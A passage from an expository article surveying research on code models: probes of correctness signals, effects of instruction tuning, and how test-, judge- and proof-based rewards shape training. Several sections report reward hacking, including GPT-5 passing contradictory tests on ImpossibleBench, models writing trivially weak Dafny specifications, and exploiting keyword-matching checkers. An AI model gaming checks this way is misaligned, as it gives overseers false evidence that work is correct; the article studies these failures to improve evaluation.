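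The probe reached an AUC of 0.881, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen solved task a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one 88.1% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the internal states, the probe still reached 0.842.

Despite the paper's title, the probe can't detect whether a program is correct, because the model hasn't written one yet. It can only estimate the model's chance of success, and much of that estimate may reflect the difficulty of the task. Suppose that a third of the tasks are easy, a third medium and a third hard, and that the model solves 80%, 30% and 5% of them. A probe that picked up only these three difficulty levels would have an AUC of 0.85. Di Cicco adjusted for length but not for difficulty. A model could also recognize that a task is beyond it without knowing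 the correct solution.

Qwen3-4B's poor record at repairing its own programs suggests that it often lacked the ability to write correct ones. Di Cicco showed the model each failed program with its error output and asked for a fix. With up to four further attempts per task, the model repaired only 20 of the 266 failures. It should have done better if it had been able to write the correct programs and had merely followed a bad habit, although a limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt may have caused some of the failures.

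### Right and wrong programs for the same problem

To separate difficulty from correctness, one can compare programs written for the same problem. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did this with Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and a probe tried to predict which ones would pass. These are the AUCs for all programs together and for pairs that answer the same problem:

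| Where the probe read the internal state | Qwen3-Coder, all | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| end of the written code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| when asked whether the code is correct | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

All ten programs for a problem share the same prompt, so a probe applied at the end of the prompt must have an AUC near 0.5 when comparing them. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe still did almost as well overall as one that could use the finished code. An AUC of nearly 0.9 can therefore come almost entirely from recognizing hard problems, and this probably explains much of Di Cicco's result.

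The gpt-oss results are better evidence of a correctness signal. Given one passing and one failing program for the same problem, the probe at the end of the code ranked the passing one higher 78% of the time. But when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on another, that rate fell to 62% and the overall AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.673.

Predictions about which problems a model will solve transferred better. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on contest problems scored 0.656 on tasks that use software libraries, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on those tasks. The probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct also hardly changed between languages, but it was a weaker signal to begin with.

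The models' own verdicts were right only 57% to 74% of the time, with errors on correct and incorrect programs weighted equally, when guessing would give 50%. On one set of contest problems, 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed, but it judged only 45% of them correct. The model was better at writing correct programs than at recognizing them, which is the opposite of what the misalignment diagnosis would suggest. However, it had to judge without reasoning first. On a sample of 498 programs, reasoning raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%.

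### Is there a general correctness signal?

Even a signal that separates right from wrong programs may depend on the kind of error. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their best method averages a model's internal states over correct programs and over incorrect ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction". The method scores a program as more likely to be correct the further its state lies in this direction.

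They used these directions to pick the correct program out of four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Directions built from other tasks in the same benchmark succeeded 56.7% of the time on BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, and 52.8% on HumanEval. Directions built from a different benchmark succeeded 35.2% and 44.4% of the time, respectively. No single way of prompting the model or choosing which token's state to record worked best in all cases.

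Correct and incorrect programs written independently differ in many ways besides the error. To isolate the error, Ribeiro and colleagues made small edits to correct programs and kept the versions that failed their tests. One kind of edit deletes part of a sum, such as changing `n+1` to `n` in the summing function. On BigCodeBench, directions built from these pairs picked the correct version in 83.3% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But they picked the correct program out of four only 19.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

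So the models' states contain information about small faults of this kind, but that information isn't a general signal of correctness. Rewriting the faulty programs with different names and structure barely changed the results, so the directions probably weren't just detecting superficial differences. On HumanEval, the single-fault directions still picked the correct program 47.6% of the time, so the failure on BigCodeBench may be due as much to that benchmark as to the models.

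None of this shows that a model uses the signal. To test whether a model uses it to judge programs, Campos and colleagues copied a small part of the internal state from one judgment into another. When they did this in some layers, the model gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time. But in gpt-oss, the part of the state that controlled the answer carried almost no information about whether the answer was right.

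These edits changed only the model's verdict on existing code. As with the Karel probes, whether the model uses the information when writing code remains untested. One could test this directly by pushing the model's internal state in a direction associated with correctness as it writes, and counting how many more programs pass than after an equally large push in a random direction.

### What instruction tuning changes

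Training can also change how a model fails without changing much of what it knows. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In some tests the model had to fill a gap in existing code, and in others it completed code from a description. For each model and benchmark, they also sorted a sample of 50 failures by type. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the results were:

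| Task | Solved, base | Solved, tuned | Failures with extra code, base | Failures with extra code, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill a gap (HumanEval Infilling) | 71.0% | 61.9% | 10% | 48% |
| fill a gap (SAFIM) | 48.0% | 46.4% | 22% | 22% |
| fill a gap (ClassEval) | 79.9% | 74.9% | 2% | 4% |
| complete a method (ClassEval) | 35.9% | 58.3% | 6% | 48% |
| complete a function (BigCodeBench) | 39.7% | 46.5% | 0% | 6% |

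Extra code means the model added something unnecessary, such as another function or code that continues past the gap. The rest of the program might be fine.

In the first row, the base model failed 29% of the tasks. About 80% of its sampled failures were wrong or incomplete code, which is roughly 23% of all tasks. The tuned model failed 38% of the tasks, and 52% of its sampled failures were wrong or incomplete code, which is about 20% of all tasks. So apparently wrong code became no more common, and the whole decline came from extra code. These estimates are rough because the samples were only 50 failures each, but they fit the view that tuning changed what the model tried to produce. Its training examples were complete responses to requests, so it had learned to write those rather than only the missing line.

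The base model had a similar problem when completing methods. In 52% of its sampled failures there, it mixed so much ordinary language into the code that the result wouldn't parse. After tuning, that share fell to 6%. Part of the gain from tuning therefore came from writing code that parsed.

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model themselves and tested it during training. After 5% of the first dataset, or about 3,750 examples, its score on completing methods had risen from 35.9% to 50.5%. On HumanEval it scored 81.7% both then and after the remaining 180,000 or so examples. The fast early gain suggests the tuning mostly brought out existing ability. But the model's BigCodeBench completion score fell from 39.7% to 27.9% over the whole process, and the experiment can't show whether it lost the ability or only stopped using it.

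### Results that would separate the two diagnoses

The clearest test changes the prompt but not the model. If removing an unrelated buggy function makes the next function correct, the model already had the knowledge. The new prompt must not contain hints about the solution, because a worked example or an error message could supply the missing knowledge. Codex did better on prompts without buggy code, which is roughly this kind of evidence.

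A second test has the model write several programs and then selects one. If the selection is based on test results, a higher score shows only that the model can produce a correct program, as with pass@k. The model has to make the selection itself to show that it can also recognize a correct program. When it chooses between one passing and one failing program for the same problem, its chance of being right is the same-problem AUC. Qwen3-Coder would be right about 63% of the time if it chose by its own probability of answering "Yes", compared with 50% for a coin toss, so it has some unused knowledge, but not much.

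If wrong programs come from missing knowledge, neither method should help much, and training on what programs do should help more than the same amount of other training. That gain should also extend to unfamiliar programs.

The same model can fail on one problem because it lacks knowledge and on another because of what training rewarded. If it writes `range(1, n)` only after other buggy functions, it needs a different objective or a cleaner prompt. If it writes the same line in an empty file and also misjudges what the line does, it is missing knowledge about `range`.

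## Does training on tests teach correctness, or how to pass tests?

Rewarding a model for passing tests should discourage it from repeating common bugs, but the reward is only as reliable as the tests. If the tests are incomplete, wrong programs can pass. For example, a program that only stores two answers can pass two tests for the summing function. Tests can also be too strict, rejecting correct programs because they check for something the specification doesn't require.

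*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures the two faults separately. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

### Wrong programs that pass and right programs that fail

The EvalPlus project drew attention to incomplete tests in 2023, when its enlarged test set, HumanEval+, lowered almost every model's score. Larger collections of problems have the same weakness. According to He and colleagues, 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass its tests are logically correct but too slow for the tests people wrote for the contests.

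Tests can easily miss slow programs. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a program walks each path separately. If the tests are all random trees, which are shallow, the program finishes quickly, but on a single chain of 100,000 nodes it needs about five billion steps.

Precision is lowest on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote programs for the hardest group, only 18% of those that passed the tests in TACO, a third collection, were correct. When correct programs are rare, precision can be this low even if the tests accept few of the wrong ones. For example, if 1% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests accept all of these plus 4.5% of the wrong ones, about 18% of the accepted programs are correct. So rewards are least reliable on the problems where the model has most to learn.

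The opposite fault is common in tests from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flaws in the unaudited problems.

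In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In one task, a program must read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a function that finds modular roots, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

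OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human reviewers judged 249 broken. Some tests are too strict, and others accept incomplete fixes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

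A model can pass a coding task because the tests are weak, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the original fix. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the name of a required parameter from a later version of the software.

These audits concern evaluation, but developers can also train on the same tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so in one experiment, using problems from SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a model writes eight correct patches for the type-hint task and only one happens to use the name `get_annotation`. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO gives that patch an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven a negative advantage, so the model learns to prefer the patch with that arbitrary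 name over seven equally good ones.

### Training with better tests

To find out how much test quality matters in training, He and colleagues built HardTests, a collection of 26,600 contest problems with new tests. A language model wrote programs that generate inputs, including inputs meant to break slow or careless solutions. Human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs.

They then trained two copies of Qwen3 4B with GRPO on the same 5,000 or so problems. One copy earned its rewards on TACO's tests and the other on the new ones. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on its own solutions to 4,989 problems, one per problem, choosing either wrong solutions, correct ones or a random mix. The scores are for 105 problems from LiveCodeBench:

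| Further training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| rewards from TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| rewards from the new tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |
| fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 34.0 | 54.9 |
| fine-tuning on a random mix | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| fine-tuning on correct solutions | 36.0 | 60.0 |

The better tests led to better programs, as judged by tests that neither copy had trained on. But the evidence is weak, because the gap is fewer than three problems in pass@1 and eight in pass@10, with only one training run for each set of tests. TACO's tests also reject more correct programs, so the comparison can't show how much of the harm came from accepting wrong programs and how much from rejecting correct ones.

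When NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning project discarded solutions that failed their tests, it also changed the mix of problems, so it couldn't isolate the effect of correctness. The fine-tuning experiment by He and colleagues kept the problems and the number of examples fixed. Training on correct solutions led to higher scores than training on wrong ones, by 2 points on pass@1 and 5 points on pass@10. But all three fine-tuned models did worse than the original on pass@1, so the correctness of the examples mattered less than the fine-tuning itself.

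Making tests stricter can also make them reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught wrong programs but also failed correct ones, because the inputs were outside the problem's stated limits. Other tests ran so long that most correct solutions timed out. The project checked new tests against programs known to be correct and removed a limited number of tests that many of these programs failed.

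*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) proposes a different way to limit the damage. It selects tests that catch different faulty programs, then bases the reward on the share of tests passed. If one of 20 tests is wrong, a correct program gets no reward under all-or-nothing scoring, even though it passes 95% of the tests. But a program with a real but rare bug may also pass 95%.

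### Random errors and blind spots

Models can tolerate many errors in the reward if the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP's short Python problems. With a certain probability, they inverted every test result for a whole group of programs. With correct results, the model reached an average reward of 0.890 on 90 validation problems. With an error probability of up to 20%, the average stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about two points lower. (The uncertainty is larger than these differences, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.)

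GRPO makes this result less surprising. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.2, the expected advantage is 60% of its normal size but still has the right sign. The model therefore gets a usable signal on average, although clipping and other details of the algorithm complicate the effect.

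Faulty tests usually accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors don't average out as random errors do. If random errors flip 20% of verdicts, a correct program gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.2. If the tests always accept one particular kind of wrong program, it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct program, and longer training on the same tests won't separate the two.

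Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such blind spots with sums of decimal numbers, for which they always knew the right answer. They trained two small models with deliberately faulty checkers:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| rejects correct answers in a common format | rises more slowly, but to a similar level |
| accepts wrong answers close to the right one | stalls below the normal level |
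| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stalls below the normal level |
| accepts any answer containing "python" | falls to almost zero |

With the first keyword, the model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound reasoning. With the second, it began writing code-like text and inventing the output. Both checkers had the same kind of fault, so the outcome depended on what else the model did when it used the rewarded word.

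A checker's initial error rate poorly predicts how much it will harm training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than a checker that allowed near misses on both sides, yet it led to worse results, especially for the larger model. Using a correct checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the stalled runs, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" took a correct checker at every second step.

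If the same holds for code, incomplete tests should usually do more harm than overly strict ones, because a model can often learn to avoid what triggers a false rejection. The exception is a test that rejects every solution the model is likely to write, like the one that required `get_annotation`. Egashira and colleagues did not test code, where one program can contain several errors that the tests miss.

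### Tests that contradict the specification

A model may pass a faulty test because it misunderstands the task, or it may understand the task and follow the test anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models follow the test. It alters the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that no program can both meet the description and pass. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the model to put the description first and to stop and report a faulty test. The ideal score is 0% because every pass violates the description.

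GPT-5 (2025) passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones, and only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The 54% is more troubling than the 76% because a model could interpret a single altered test as a correction to an unclear description, but two tests that require different results from the same call can't both be right.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, switching from a looser prompt to the strictest one lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

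A stricter prompt adds no knowledge of programming, so GPT-5 could already recognize most of the contradictions on LiveCodeBench. Its high rate with the looser prompt came from what it was trying to do. The strict prompt's warning that the tests might be wrong is useful information, but a model could also have found that out by comparing the tests with the description.

The benchmark doesn't show that test-based rewards caused this behavior, because it compares finished models rather than one model before and after such training. OpenAI's audits suggest how it could arise. When a test requires something that the description omits, a model that can see the test gets more reward by following the test. Training on many such tasks could teach a model that tests take priority over descriptions. An experimenter could check this by training two copies of a model, one of them only on tasks whose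 tests and descriptions agree, and comparing their scores on the impossible tasks.

### A language model as the judge

Tests take time to write and run, so some developers have a language model read each program and judge it instead. Plesner and colleagues tried this on MBPP by having a judge predict whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B started with an average reward of 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 when it trained on real test results. It peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in only one training run, but the drop in peak reward with the smaller judge is far larger than any drop from 20% random errors.

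Judges can miss even obvious faults. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an evaluation of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and two versions of it trained with GRPO. One version had earned its rewards by passing tests and the other by satisfying a strong judge. Fetanat does not say which problems they trained on. The evaluation used 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP, and Qwen2.5 72B judged the answers with a reference solution to compare them with:

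| Model | Invalid Python, first run | Invalid Python, repeat | Judge's pass@32, first run | Judge's pass@32, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before GRPO | 0.4% | 0.4% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| trained with tests | 0.4% | 63.0% | 95.7% | 92.7% |
| trained with a judge | 0.4% | 66.9% | 96.7% | 94.0% |

Most of the invalid programs had an extra closing parenthesis, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The judge's scores fell by only about 3 points, even though most of the trained models' answers could no longer run.

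The broken code can't be attributed to the judge-based reward, because the model trained with tests failed in the same way and neither trained model had this problem in the first run. Fetanat could not identify the cause because the records of the model files and settings were incomplete, but it may have been a fault in how the trained models were stored or loaded.

The fall in the judge's scores also looks small because pass@32 needs only one approved answer per problem. With one attempt, the judge-trained model scored 68.1% in the repeat, compared with 84.1% for the original model, so the judge's scores did reflect some of the damage.

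A controlled check gives better evidence about the judge. Fetanat added an extra bracket to almost all of the original model's answers, and the judge still approved 60% of the altered answers, compared with 84% of the same answers before the change. If this judge supplied the reward, valid programs would still receive more reward on average, but programs that cannot run would be rewarded more than half the time.

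The MBPP prompts in this study left out the function names that the tests expected. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the share of MBPP problems that the original model solved within 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

### Proof as the reward

A proof covers every allowed input, so it removes the problem of untested cases. A verifier such as Dafny takes a program and its specification and generates proof obligations, the claims that must hold for the program to be correct. An automatic solver then tries to prove each one. The simplest reward is 1 if the solver proves them all and 0 otherwise.

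Ma and colleagues identify two difficulties with that reward. When a model has to write both the program and the proof, most attempts at a hard task fail and earn the same zero. A model can also make the task easier by weakening the specification, or by telling the verifier to assume a claim instead of proving it. They fixed the specification in advance, penalized both shortcuts, and gave partial credit for the obligations that a program met:

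$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

Here N is the number of obligations in category c, e is the number of failures the verifier reports, and w is the category's weight. Suppose a task has three claims about the result, with weight 1, and two about safe memory access, with weight 0.5. A program that fails one claim about the result scores (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78. A complete proof earns 2 more points, so a nearly right program always scores lower than one with a full proof.

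The largest model they trained, Qwen3.6 35B, had these verification rates on held-out Dafny problems:

| Training | Proof only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| reward for a complete proof only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The last two rewards use the same verifier and specifications, so the same programs count as correct under both. They differ in how much information they give the model about its failures, and that difference accounts for most of the gain in the right-hand column. Ouyang and colleagues' static checker beat tests for a similar reason. Ma and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the held-out problems, which inflates all the trained results, but probably not enough to explain a 22-point gap.

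A verifier rejects a correct program if its proof is incomplete, so the verification rate can rise without more programs being correct. Ma and colleagues had a second model, trained only to write proofs, replace the proof in each submission without changing the program. In 165 of 1,589 held-out attempts, the original submission failed and the version with the new proof passed. That raised the verification rate from 61.9% to 72.3%, so more than a quarter of the rejected programs had been correct.

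The skill carried over to Rust programs checked by Verus, although the model's reinforcement learning had included neither Rust nor Verus. After training on Dafny, the model's score on HumanEval problems in Rust rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. Lean may be harder to train on. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a benchmark on which the best single model from 2025, without special training, solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks, 30.9% of the Verus tasks and 17.9% of the Lean tasks. Lean leaves more of the proof for the model to write, so a model rewarded only for complete proofs would earn the reward even less often.

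### What the specification leaves out

Checking code with proofs instead of tests can still let a wrong program through if the specification is incomplete. Take a function that should return the position of the first x in a list, or the list's length if x isn't there. Its specification can have three parts: the result lies between 0 and the length, any result below the length is a position that holds x, and no earlier position holds x. Without the third part, a program that always returns the length can be proved to meet the specification, even though it reports x as missing when x is in the list.

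Models find such gaps when they write the specifications themselves. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model received Dafny code and earned rewards for specifications that the verifier found consistent with the code. The model learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true. The researchers added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, so someone first had to supply a good reference.

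Even a fixed specification may describe only part of the job. For each SWE-bench problem in their study, Ma and colleagues had a smaller Python program that models the required behavior, with a specification for Nagini, a Python verifier. In one experiment, their model had to write and prove such a program and also fix the real project. Before training, 76.1% of its attempts included a verified program, but only 59.6% included a fix that passed the project's tests, so at least 16.5% combined a valid proof with a patch that failed the tests. Some of those patches may have been correct, since the tests come from the benchmark that OpenAI found to be flawed.

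Training with both kinds of reward, and with the proof-writing model's help, raised the share of successful fixes to 72.5%. Without that help, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, but showed no statistically detectable upward trend over the run. These results are only modest evidence that learning to prove a model of the behavior helps with the real code, because training also directly rewarded fixes that passed the tests.

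Some researchers would conclude that better tests and proofs can close the gap. This is plausible for contest problems and small functions, where the description is nearly complete and most errors come from untested inputs. HardTests and the Dafny results both suggest this, and OpenAI notes that newer models make faulty tests easier to find.

Others would say that any checkable reward teaches a model to satisfy the check, and that the remaining gap lies in the specification. This view fits repository work better. When the tests for the modular-root function require three fixes and the description mentions only one, a stronger checker can't determine what the user wanted. But the view is too strong if it means that models learn nothing beyond the check. The Dafny-trained model also improved under a verifier it had not trained with. On LiveCodeBench tasks where the tests conflicted with the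 description, GPT-5 almost always followed the description under the strictest prompt, but with similarly strict instructions it still followed the tests on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks.

A more direct experiment would give a model some requirements only in words during training, leaving them out of both the tests and the formal specification. If the model's programs met those requirements more often after training, it would have learned something about following specifications, whereas if they met them less often, it would have learned to neglect requirements that weren't checked.

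Using proofs to close the gap also requires people to specify fully what they want. The median specification in the Dafny benchmark has 16 lines and makes two claims about the result. For the programs based on real software issues, the median specification has 117 lines and makes eight such claims, and any of those lines could contain a mistake.
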